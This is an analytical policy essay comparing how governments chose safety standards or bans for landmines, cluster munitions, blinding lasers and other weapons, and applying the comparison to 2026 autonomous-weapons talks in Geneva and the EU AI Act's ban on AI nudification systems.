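Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because a member at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no provision for this. At their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to remain engaged.

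The American negotiators in Oslo had argued that the wartime rule infringed a country's right to defend itself, and Ukraine is the kind of case they had in mind. Russia, which is not bound by the ban, invaded Ukraine and uses mines against it. But a right to suspend the treaty when attacked would defeat much of its purpose, and Ukraine accepted the rule when it joined.

The rule has kept Ukraine in the treaty but has not clearly stopped it from using mines. Ukraine has received American mines, and companies and individuals there also appear to be making their own, according to social media posts collected by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The rule may be more useful after the war, when Ukraine will still have a legal duty to destroy its stocks and clear its land.

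The same rule gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave the treaty early. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that the country faced no immediate military threat and that withdrawal would let it prepare for changes in its security. If Finland had waited until Russia attacked, it would have been too late to leave.

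## Explanations for why safeguards or bans prevailed

Finland obeyed the mine ban for more than a decade and left once its army decided it needed mines again. Many researchers would have expected this, because they think a weapon's military value is the main factor in whether governments restrict it. But Finland had given up its mines while they still had some value, so other factors must matter too.

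Most of this research is about why governments restrict some weapons and not others. Its explanations don't always answer the narrower question of why governments choose a safety standard in one case and a ban in another. The ratings in the table are judgements based on each weapon's history, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Case | Value to the main owners | Who suffers when things go wrong | Can outsiders check compliance? | Forum | Public campaign | Outcome |
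|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mines, 1907 | High | Merchant and neutral ships, and the owner's navy | Hardly | Peace conference with all the great naval powers | Little | Safety standards |
| Land mines, 1996 | Fairly high for several large armies | Mostly civilians | Hardly, because nobody tests failure rates | CCW, by consensus | Strong | Safety standards |
| Land mines, 1997 | The same, but most of those armies' governments stayed out | Mostly civilians | Largely, because any new minefield is a breach | Supporters of a ban, with a two-thirds vote available | Strong | Total ban |
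| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High, but the largest owners stayed out | Mostly civilians | Largely, by examining the design | Supporters of a ban, with a two-thirds vote available | Strong | Ban with a technical exception |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | The owner in a theft or accident, bystanders from fallout | Tests mostly, locks hardly | Owners' own decisions, and treaties led by a few powers | Strong | Safety features without a treaty, and no ban that the owners accept |
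| Binary chemical weapons | Low to moderate | The owner's troops and people near its depots | Yes, with inspectors | Conference on Disarmament, by consensus | Moderate | Total ban |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Enemy soldiers | Partly, because a designer's purpose is hard to prove | CCW, by consensus | Little | Ban on lasers designed to blind |

### Military value

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, looks for the features of a weapon that make governments accept or resist rules about it. His examples range from the medieval church's ban on crossbows to the cluster munitions treaty. He identifies six features: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how much it upsets the balance of power, and how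 notorious it is with the public.

He thinks effectiveness probably matters most. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies that other weapons can't, or because it wins wars. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside bunkers with burning liquid, and governments have limited their use near civilians but never banned their use against troops. Nuclear weapons can decide a war, and the states that have them have accepted no specific rules on using them in war.

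Watts also notes that governments have sometimes accepted limits on a widely deployed weapon while refusing to ban it. This comes close to explaining why governments choose safety features over bans. If a weapon is too useful to give up, its owners may still agree to a condition they can meet, as the naval powers did in 1907 and the large armies did in 1996.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), whether governments want to restrict a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to political stability. Whether a restriction works then depends on how clearly governments can define it, whether armies can follow it in war, whether rivals can check each other's compliance, and how many countries have to agree. The paper draws partly on the legal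 scholar Rebecca Crootof, who adds that governments resist banning a weapon when nothing else can do the same job.

In all these accounts, military value is hard to measure separately from the outcome. According to Watts, chemical weapons never offered much of an advantage, which helps to explain why governments gave them up. Scharre and Lamberth argue instead that gas is useful because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which slow soldiers down and spoil their aim, and that governments gave it up because they feared retaliation and disliked the suffering. The two accounts explain the same ban with nearly opposite ratings of the weapon's usefulness. If a ban counts as evidence that a weapon was of little use, no ban can disprove the theory that governments give up weapons because they have little military value.

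A fairer way to test an explanation is to compare two weapons that the same governments discussed under the same rules at nearly the same time. The CCW review conference of 1995–96 allows this comparison because it banned blinding lasers but only regulated mines.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and burn out the optical sensors on enemy vehicles. The same beam can permanently blind a soldier who is looking through a sight. Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban on anti-personnel lasers in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts. The ICRC argued that doctors could not repair a blinded eye, that there was no equivalent of an artificial limb to replace it, and that blinded veterans would need support for life. It made this case mostly to officials and did little to mobilise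 the public.

The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted a national policy against using them and became one of the ban's leading supporters. Governments still disagreed about what to forbid. France and Germany wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever the device. Britain and the United States wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Because the British and American position prevailed, the protocol of October 1995 leaves rangefinders and anti-sensor lasers legal, even though they can blind people by accident. The protocol combines this narrow ban with a general duty of care, which requires armies to take precautions with these lasers, including training.

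Few armies had much to lose from a ban on blinding lasers. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development, but these seem to have been meant mainly for targeting optical equipment. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the protocol banning blinding lasers still permits "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and so have much the same effect on the battlefield as the banned weapons. They find it hard to say why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, but the ban has held.

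The dazzler let armies keep most of the military benefit of laser weapons with less lasting harm, as American negotiators hoped the timer would do for mines. It escaped the ban because the protocol defines the forbidden weapon by whether the injury is permanent. The Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine by who sets it off, so it also bans mines with timers. If the negotiators in Oslo had defined the forbidden mine by how long it stayed dangerous, mines with timers would have escaped the ban too.

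By 1995, mines had injured far more people than lasers had, and the campaign against them was much larger. If harm or public pressure had decided the outcome, the conference would have banned mines before blinding lasers. But armies had millions of mines in their depots and had written them into their war plans, whereas hardly any had deployed a laser designed to blind people. This comparison is good evidence that military value and deployment matter, at least where every government has a veto. It isn't conclusive, because people's fear of blindness may also have made the lasers easier to condemn.

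### The same weapon in two forums

The forum was the biggest change between May 1996, when governments regulated mines, and September 1997, when they banned them. The Geneva talks required consensus, while the Oslo talks could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the governments voting there had already endorsed a ban. Military value cannot explain the different outcomes, because mines were as useful to an army in 1997 as in 1996. Negotiators also had nearly the same evidence about casualties and self-destruct timers.

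Rutherford, in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, found a precedent for the Mine Ban Treaty in the Hague peace conference of 1899, which called for bans on expanding bullets and poison gas. Both processes were quick, used majority voting and went ahead without the support of many major powers. Cottrell (2009), in *Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement*, treats the treaty as a replacement for the CCW's mine rules and seeks to explain the change through the legitimacy of the older institution. The term "replacement" fits the treaty's members better than other states, because the revised CCW rules are still the main limit on mines for Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

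The ban needed both a different voting rule and a different group of states. According to Sandoz of the ICRC, nearly half of the 51 states at the last Geneva session supported a total ban, which means 25 at most. Oslo's two-thirds rule would have required 34, so a ban at Geneva would still have fallen at least nine votes short under that rule. If Oslo had kept Geneva's consensus rule, the United States could have held out alone for its exception.

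That calculation is reliable only if governments would have taken the same positions under either rule, which is doubtful. Some diplomats in Geneva may have kept quiet about a ban because they knew it could not pass, and others may have supported one because it was safe to do so.

The comparison is the strongest available, but it is imperfect because support for a ban was growing throughout the period. Maslen and Herby write that more than 40 states already backed a ban when the Geneva conference closed, and 97 states had signed the Brussels declaration by June 1997. Some of that growth came from the new process, as governments saw that a ban was achievable and did not want to be left out. The rest might have happened anyway, and there is no way to tell how much growth each accounts for.

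The Geneva conference also influenced the one in Oslo, because disappointment with the result in Geneva helped to start the Ottawa process. A stricter standard in 1996 might have satisfied enough governments to prevent a ban in 1997, and a complete failure might have led to a ban sooner. So comparing the two conferences cannot show what would have happened in Oslo if the Geneva conference had never met.

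The forum and procedures used to negotiate a treaty can explain only its text, which armies may not follow. The 1899 conference used the same procedures to forbid expanding bullets and shells filled with poison gas. Most armies have kept to the rule on bullets, but both sides used gas in the First World War. In 2017 a conference of willing states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

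Consensus does not always lead to safety standards, either. Governments negotiating by consensus agreed to ban blinding lasers and, at the Conference on Disarmament, chemical weapons. But CCW members failed to agree on modest limits for anti-vehicle mines or, in 2011, on cluster munitions. Under consensus, the result is whatever the most reluctant government will accept. For a weapon that armies value highly, that is usually either a rule its owners can already meet or no rule.

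### Campaigns and stigma

The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners had changed what governments wanted, as well as putting pressure on them. For most of the twentieth century, armies and lawyers had treated landmines as ordinary weapons. Campaigners and doctors collected field hospital records that showed how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs of amputees let people see the injuries behind those figures. Campaigners also compared mines with chemical weapons, which most people already found repulsive, and some of that disgust carried over to mines.

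Watts accepts that lobbying can overcome the features that normally protect a weapon from a ban. Mines were effective and widely deployed, but patient lobbying made them notorious enough for many governments to ban. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause 2014) reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear disarmament and concludes that they need substantial resources and strategic partners, and do best when policy is uncertain and the issue can be presented in a new way. Crootof is more cautious and calls public opinion "far from decisive".

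The cases support her caution, since they show that a campaign is neither necessary for a ban nor enough to secure one. By May 1996, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was four years old, had lobbied delegates in Geneva and had published lists of the governments that stood in the way, but it got only safety standards. States banned blinding lasers without any comparable public movement, and decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons have not persuaded the states that own them to give them up.

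Campaigning explains more about what happened to safety features once governments had decided to negotiate a ban. If people see a weapon as shameful, a government that asks for an exception has to justify itself. The cluster munitions negotiators wrote a draft that banned all such weapons but left a space for exclusions, so a government that wanted to keep a particular type had to argue for excluding it from the ban. In Geneva in 1996, by contrast, supporters of each restriction had to persuade the armies.

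Petrova, who studied both the mine and the cluster munitions treaties, adds that new norms can gain support quickly because great powers oppose them. In Oslo, the other delegations united against the American demands and came to see refusing them as a test of whether the ban was serious. Opposition from the United States, Russia and China seems to have helped the treaty gain members quickly, but those three countries still did not join.

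The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test for this school, because five democracies that had accepted the norm for years dropped it within months of one another when they felt threatened. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) advises campaigners in these "challenging times" to change their messages, partnerships and tactics, and to intensify their efforts. This advice assumes that stigma is still worth building, which may be right, since more than 160 states remain in the treaty.

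Scharre and Lamberth wrote before those exits but offer a better explanation for them. They argue that armies in the middle of a war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that law and international disapproval are not enough. The mine ban didn't protect Finland in this way, because Russia was free to use mines whatever Finland did. But reciprocity doesn't explain why Finland joined in 2012, since Russia was no more bound then than in 2025. Most likely, Finland thought in 2012 that an invasion was improbable and no longer thinks so.

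### Clear definitions and rules that others can check

With a simple rule such as "no gas", every army knows what it may do and what to expect from its enemy. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Between the world wars, governments tried to limit how submarines and bombers could attack. Navies and air forces showed some restraint at first, then found the limits impractical and abandoned them. On this view, a safety standard is harder to maintain than a ban, because armies keep the weapon and have to remember the conditions on its use.

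The mine and cluster munitions treaties only partly fit. They open with an unconditional promise never to use the weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth note that the complicated rules are hidden in the definitions. They suspect that the drafters wanted the moral force of a total prohibition and so put the necessary compromises there. They think this can work for existing weapons, whose designs are well known. For new weapons, they recommend defining the ban by the weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because technical details go out of date. For example, the 1899 ban covered only gas-filled projectiles, so Germany began its gas attacks in the First World War with canisters.

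Clarity is a good explanation of why some restrictions last, but it does little to explain why governments chose a ban over a safety standard. Anti-personnel mines were no easier to recognise in 1997, when governments agreed to ban them, than in 1996, when they agreed to safety standards. Austria removed the word "primarily" from its definition after the most active governments had committed to a strict ban, so the clear wording followed from the decision.

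Verification raises a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as a warning that compliance can be hard to verify. Trabucco, a specialist in military law, contrasts the fragile rule on expanding bullets with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has strong institutions behind it. But Scharre and Lamberth count the bullet rule among agreements that succeeded without formal inspections. They argue that governments only need some way to see what their rivals are doing, and that satellites or ordinary observation may be enough.

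The lack of verification did not stop governments from adopting bans on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, or the safety standards of 1907 and 1996. It has had more influence on the details of the rules. The cluster munitions negotiators chose a design that inspectors could examine, while in 1996 an army with unreliable mines could accept the limits on failure rates at little risk, because nobody would check compliance.

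### Who gets hurt and who can pay

The nuclear record suggests that owners adopt safety features without a treaty mainly when they would suffer from a failure themselves. The naval rules of 1907 fit this pattern, because their strictest limit applied to drifting mines, which also endangered the navy that laid them.

This explains which safety features exist, but it predicts bans less well, because governments do not ban only the weapons whose failures hurt outsiders. Binary chemical shells were safer for their owners, and governments banned them anyway. A safety feature can replace a ban only if it addresses the harm that people object to, and nobody had proposed banning chemical weapons because depots leaked.

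Cost mattered less than delegates suggested in their speeches, and unequal access to a weapon was not by itself a decisive objection to exempting it. African delegates in Oslo had good reason to resent an exception for mines that few countries besides the United States possessed. But in Dublin eleven years later, many of the same governments accepted an exception for expensive sensor-fused shells.

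### Reliability claims and field evidence

The sequence of events for mines doesn't show that failed promises turned governments against safety features. In 2002, five years after Oslo, GAO compared the Pentagon's failure rate with the count from Kuwait, and the main objections in Oslo would have applied even to a timer that never failed. Much earlier, hundreds of sea mines on Dutch beaches had shown that the 1907 standards were not protecting people, but governments did not replace those standards with a ban.

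Cluster munitions are the only case in which field evidence appeared while governments were still deciding which weapons to ban. The study of the M85 bomblet in Lebanon probably helped turn Norway against the 1% limit it had once set for itself. If negotiators had still trusted that figure, they might never have limited a lawful shell to nine submunitions.

The Pentagon had access to the same study, but it abandoned its own 1% rule when following the rule would have meant giving up its weapons. Field evidence can evidently persuade governments that are already prepared to give up a weapon, but it has much less effect on those that want to keep it.

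### What seven cases can support

The explanation that fits best combines military value with the choice of forum. Governments that value a weapon highly will accept only a safety standard they can already meet, or no new rule at all. Where decisions need consensus, they can block anything stricter. Governments that value the weapon less can adopt a ban if they meet separately, but the ban binds only them. Campaigners and field evidence influence how many governments join the separate talks and how suspicious they are of exceptions.

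Seven cases cannot prove this explanation. Eight possible factors, each present or absent, give 256 combinations, and the table contains seven of them. Other explanations could probably be made to fit as well. The factors are also correlated. A useful weapon tends to be widely deployed, its owners tend to be powerful, and powerful countries prefer forums in which they have a veto. When all of these favor the same outcome, the cases are not enough to identify which one caused it.

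Several of the cases in the table also depend on one another. The laser ban and the 1996 mine rules came from the same review conference, the 1997 treaty was a response to those rules, and the cluster munitions treaty copied the 1997 treaty's method. That leaves perhaps four independent cases. Scharre and Lamberth regard imitation of earlier bans as a cause in its own right, because a successful ban makes the next one easier.

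The choice of cases adds a further bias, because researchers study mines and cluster munitions because they ended in treaties, and write much less about weapons such as depleted-uranium shells, which no treaty specifically restricts. Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even individual personalities may matter more than the weapon's own characteristics. For example, a more accommodating chairman in Oslo might have allowed the United States a short delay, and the table would then list the 1997 treaty as a ban with a transition period.

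## Autonomous weapons and sexual deepfakes: bans combined with required safeguards

Governments can also forbid part of a technology and set technical conditions for the rest, as they did with cluster munitions. Many want a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, but a conference in Geneva failed to start treaty negotiations in November 2026. The European Union has applied such a rule since 2 December 2026 to AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

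### The simplest autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors pick up an object or a person, its software compares the signal with a stored description of a target, and it attacks if the two match. The user may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where.

A landmine works in much the same way, so the ICRC and others sometimes call it a rudimentary autonomous weapon. Its sensor is a pressure plate or a trip wire, and anything that presses or pulls hard enough fits its description of a target. Newer weapons have better sensors. Guns on warships can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, and some drones circle an area until they detect an enemy radar, then dive into it.

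Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons can cite landmines. Opponents can point to decades of civilian casualties from a device that fires without a human decision. Supporters can answer that mines kill civilians because their sensors are so crude. The cluster munitions treaty lends some support to this answer, because its technical exception covers only submunitions that can each detect and engage a single target. The negotiators in Dublin evidently regarded a limited kind of autonomy as a safety feature.

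### Forbid some, limit the rest

Most governments that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach. The treaty would forbid autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or keep under human control, and would require limits and human control for all others.

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. Armies could aim the remaining systems only at objects that are military by nature. They would also have to limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, keep them away from civilians, and have a human supervisor who could switch them off in time. The ban on targeting people resembles the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines triggered by a person's presence or contact but not anti-vehicle mines.

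Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty with both prohibitions and rules. Several of its founders, including Human Rights Watch, had worked on the mine ban. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

Limits on where a weapon operates can do more for civilians than better software. Suppose a weapon classifies 99% of vehicles correctly and searches an area that contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It would attack:

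- 10 × 99% = about 10 tanks
- 1,000 × 1% = 10 civilian vehicles.

Half of the weapon's attacks would hit civilians. In a desert with the same 10 tanks and only 10 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly attack, on average, one civilian vehicle in every ten such operations. The software is equally accurate in both places. But a limit on where the weapon is used depends on the commander, because the weapon may have nothing that prevents someone from launching it over a town.

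### The case for better engineering

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he compares robots with the soldiers they would replace, who get frightened, angry and tired. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain of a target, even if it gets shot at. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

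He also proposed a safety feature called the "ethical governor", a separate program between the software that plans an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It checks each proposed attack against stored rules from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that breaks them.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but not that robots would do better. The governor also depends on the robot's sensors and software to identify people correctly. If they mistake a farmer with a rifle for a fighter, the governor will apply the rules as if he were one. Arkin accepts that the technology is not ready and has supported a moratorium until robots can meet the required standard. He opposes a permanent ban because it would prevent anyone from finding out whether they can.

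The United States made a similar case to the CCW in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy. Its examples included munitions that automatically destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, features the United States had defended for mines in 1997.

American policy relies on testing and review. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person need not approve every target. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from its operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials normally review it before development and again before the armed forces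 field it.

Systems that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision are exempt from the directive's senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, but it does not cover mines, the simplest kind. As a national policy, it is also easy to change, just as the Pentagon dropped its 1% limit for cluster munitions with one signature.

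Human supervision is an unreliable safeguard. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Soldiers were operating the batteries, but they had seconds to decide and little reason to doubt the system's output. Both cases would have satisfied a rule that merely requires an operator to be present.

Arkin and his opponents disagree about more than error rates. Better sensors could in principle prevent mistaken targeting, but many campaigners also object that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that nobody might be clearly responsible when it kills the wrong one. The first objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon, just as the objection that mines are set off by their victims would apply even to a mine with a perfect timer.

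### What the drafts contained

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Starting in 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of their expert group, collected possible treaty provisions in a series of drafts known as the rolling text.

The 2024 and 2025 drafts followed the two-tier approach, but their prohibitions were narrower than the ICRC's. They covered weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Such weapons are arguably illegal already. The drafts did not forbid autonomous weapons that target people.

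For other systems, the drafts called for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. States were to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The drafts mentioned self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as ways to do this, but set no time limit or permitted failure rate. The 1996 mine rules set both, at 30 days for self-destruction and 10% for failures.

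Leaving out a numerical time limit makes sense because a missile-defence gun may need to stay switched on for months at sea, while a drone over a city could do great harm in ten minutes. However, almost any army can claim to have met a duty to limit duration "as appropriate". Negotiators could have set different limits for different uses, as the 1996 rules did for scattered and hand-laid mines.

In September 2026 the expert group adopted its report. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) thinks the material going to the November conference could still form the basis of a future treaty.

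### One verb in Geneva

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Once talks began, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. They then replaced the planned protocol with a "framework protocol", and later with an "instrument" that would have both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still gave states a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

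Members therefore agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without deciding what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, although the last objections in the account came from Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from both countries. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" matters as much as the choice of verb, because an instrument without either could contain only advice on good practice.

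Supporters could now take negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did over mines in 1996. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). If all 98 supporters belong to it, they make up 77% of the membership, well above the two-thirds that could have decided a vote in Oslo. At the last CCW session in 1996, support for a mine ban was below half.

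That comparison somewhat overstates the support. A campaign counted the supporters, and a government can support "a legally binding instrument" without agreeing on what to forbid. Some may also have backed one because they knew Russia would stop it. The mine ban had a simpler aim and covered an older weapon. Armies fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere are still finding new uses for autonomy, and countries that expect to need it will be reluctant to give it up. A treaty outside the CCW is quite possible, but the main producers would probably not join it.

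### Human control in Shenzhen

In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports a more specific claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

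These statements commit neither country to much, because "involved" and "control" can describe very different arrangements. A person might approve each target, supervise the weapon with the ability to stop it, or only decide to launch it. On the loosest reading, a minefield would count as being under human control, because an officer ordered troops to lay it.

China's earlier proposals show how much a ban's scope depends on how it defines the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China described the weapons of concern by five features, including the complete absence of human control and the lack of any way to stop the weapon once it had started. A ban based on this description would exempt any weapon with an off switch, so armies could keep almost every system they now have or plan to build.

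### What the EU has forbidden

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude picture. Almost any portrait from the internet will work, and a user may need only an email address to get the first few pictures free (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

Politicians are among the targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. The count includes weaker evidence, such as a page that puts a politician's biography beside a link to a nudification app. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament.

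The EU could legislate by majority, so no single government was able to block a ban. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. The article now forbids anyone to place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates:

- realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent
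- child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for example for police work.

A new paragraph 1a then narrows the ban considerably. A provider (the company or person that offers the system) breaks the ban only in two cases. In the first, making the banned material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

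Adequate safety measures are therefore a full defence for any system except one intended to make the banned material, which is prohibited regardless.

The ban on use is narrower still. It applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system in order to make the banned material, so someone who gets such an image by accident has not broken it. The ban probably does not cover private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity and the amendment did not change that definition. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) says that private individuals are covered. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home would more likely face criminal law than the AI Act.

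### A general image model

Suppose a company's image model edits five million pictures a day, and one request in 10,000 is to undress a real person. That makes 500 attempts a day. The company never intended its model for this, so the rule on intended purpose does not apply.

If the model has no safeguards and the same request works every time, the result is foreseeable and reproducible. Offering the model in the EU is then illegal, even though nearly all its customers use it for harmless things. Suppose the company then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that checks finished pictures, which together stop 99% of attempts but still let five pictures a day through. The model may well be lawful then, but the law sets no numerical threshold.

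The company also has to maintain the filter. If somebody publishes wording that gets past it, the 99% may soon fall to 50%. A provider that ignores reports of this fails the duty to correct misuse, even if its filter was excellent at release.

Safeguards are harder to require for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't add a filter to copies that people already have. Alexandersson points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited systems. A person who adapts an open model to digitally undress people, perhaps with a small add-on file, and offers the result to others can count as a provider. It is less clear whether the ban also covers someone who distributes only the original weights. That will depend largely on whether installing such an add-on is a "significant technical modification". Installation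 takes a user a few minutes, although creating the add-on required further training.

### An app built to undress people

An app advertised as a way to see anyone naked is illegal however good its safeguards are, because its intended purpose is to produce the banned material. If the owner added a filter that rejected 99% of photographs of celebrities, the app would still be illegal because it would still be meant to make naked images of everyone else.

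The owner might instead claim that the app is only for making images of people who have consented. Consent does take an image outside the ban, so a provider could try to build a lawful product on that basis. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls for such systems to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box ticked by the user does not prove that this person consented. Checking their identity document and a live photograph of them would provide stronger evidence.

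The preamble is somewhat confusing here because it mentions safeguards for systems "intended" to make the prohibited material, while Article 5 gives those systems no safeguard defence. A Commission memo is also confusing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the memo describes apps that undress people without consent as banned "unless they include adequate technical safeguards". Article 5 applies that condition only to systems with another purpose. A preamble can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the sensible reading is that consent checks help to show that an app's purpose is lawful but do not excuse an unlawful one.

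The owner could also relabel the product as a general photo editor, because the AI Act determines intended purpose largely from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Britain had tried something similar when it reclassified an anti-personnel mine as a "runway denial mine". But the renamed app would still undress people on request, so it would need adequate safeguards, and safeguards that worked would remove the reason for having the app. This safeguards requirement makes the EU rule harder to evade than the 1996 mine rules, which applied only to mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person.

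The ban still allows medical simulations made with the patient's consent, and apps that let customers try on clothes virtually if the images do not expose intimate parts. It also does not cover cartoonish pictures of adults or edits that do not increase exposure, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

### What counts as adequate

According to the preamble, measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse and letting people report it. For corrections after release, authorities should consider how the provider distributes the system, including whether it is open source.

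The standard follows the state of the art, so a filter that passes in 2026 may fail in 2028 even if it works just as well. This avoids the problem of the 1907 naval mine treaty, which became outdated as weapons changed, but it means a developer cannot know in advance exactly what standard it must meet. The article's phrase "reliably prevent" is also stricter than the preamble's "sufficiently reduce", and a company whose filter stops 99% of attempts would prefer the second.

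The 1996 mine rules set a maximum failure rate but provided no test or inspectors to enforce it. The EU has not set a rate, but its authorities can investigate and impose fines. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply without final guidance for at least the first weeks.

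### Nine of the ten largest sites

On that first day, most of the biggest nudification sites were still available in at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026, reported with Benjamin Shultz). Nine of the ten most popular were online, and the other, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the ten together had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU.

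The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. Eight removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard they found was a box for users to confirm that they had consent. Because the woman did not exist, the resulting pictures were not banned. A site that could recognise real people might legitimately have allowed this picture, but nothing suggests that any of the sites had such a system.

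Members of the European Parliament from the Green group, who wanted faster enforcement, commissioned the research. One of them, Lena Schilling, who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators had had more than four months' notice since the law entered into force in July.

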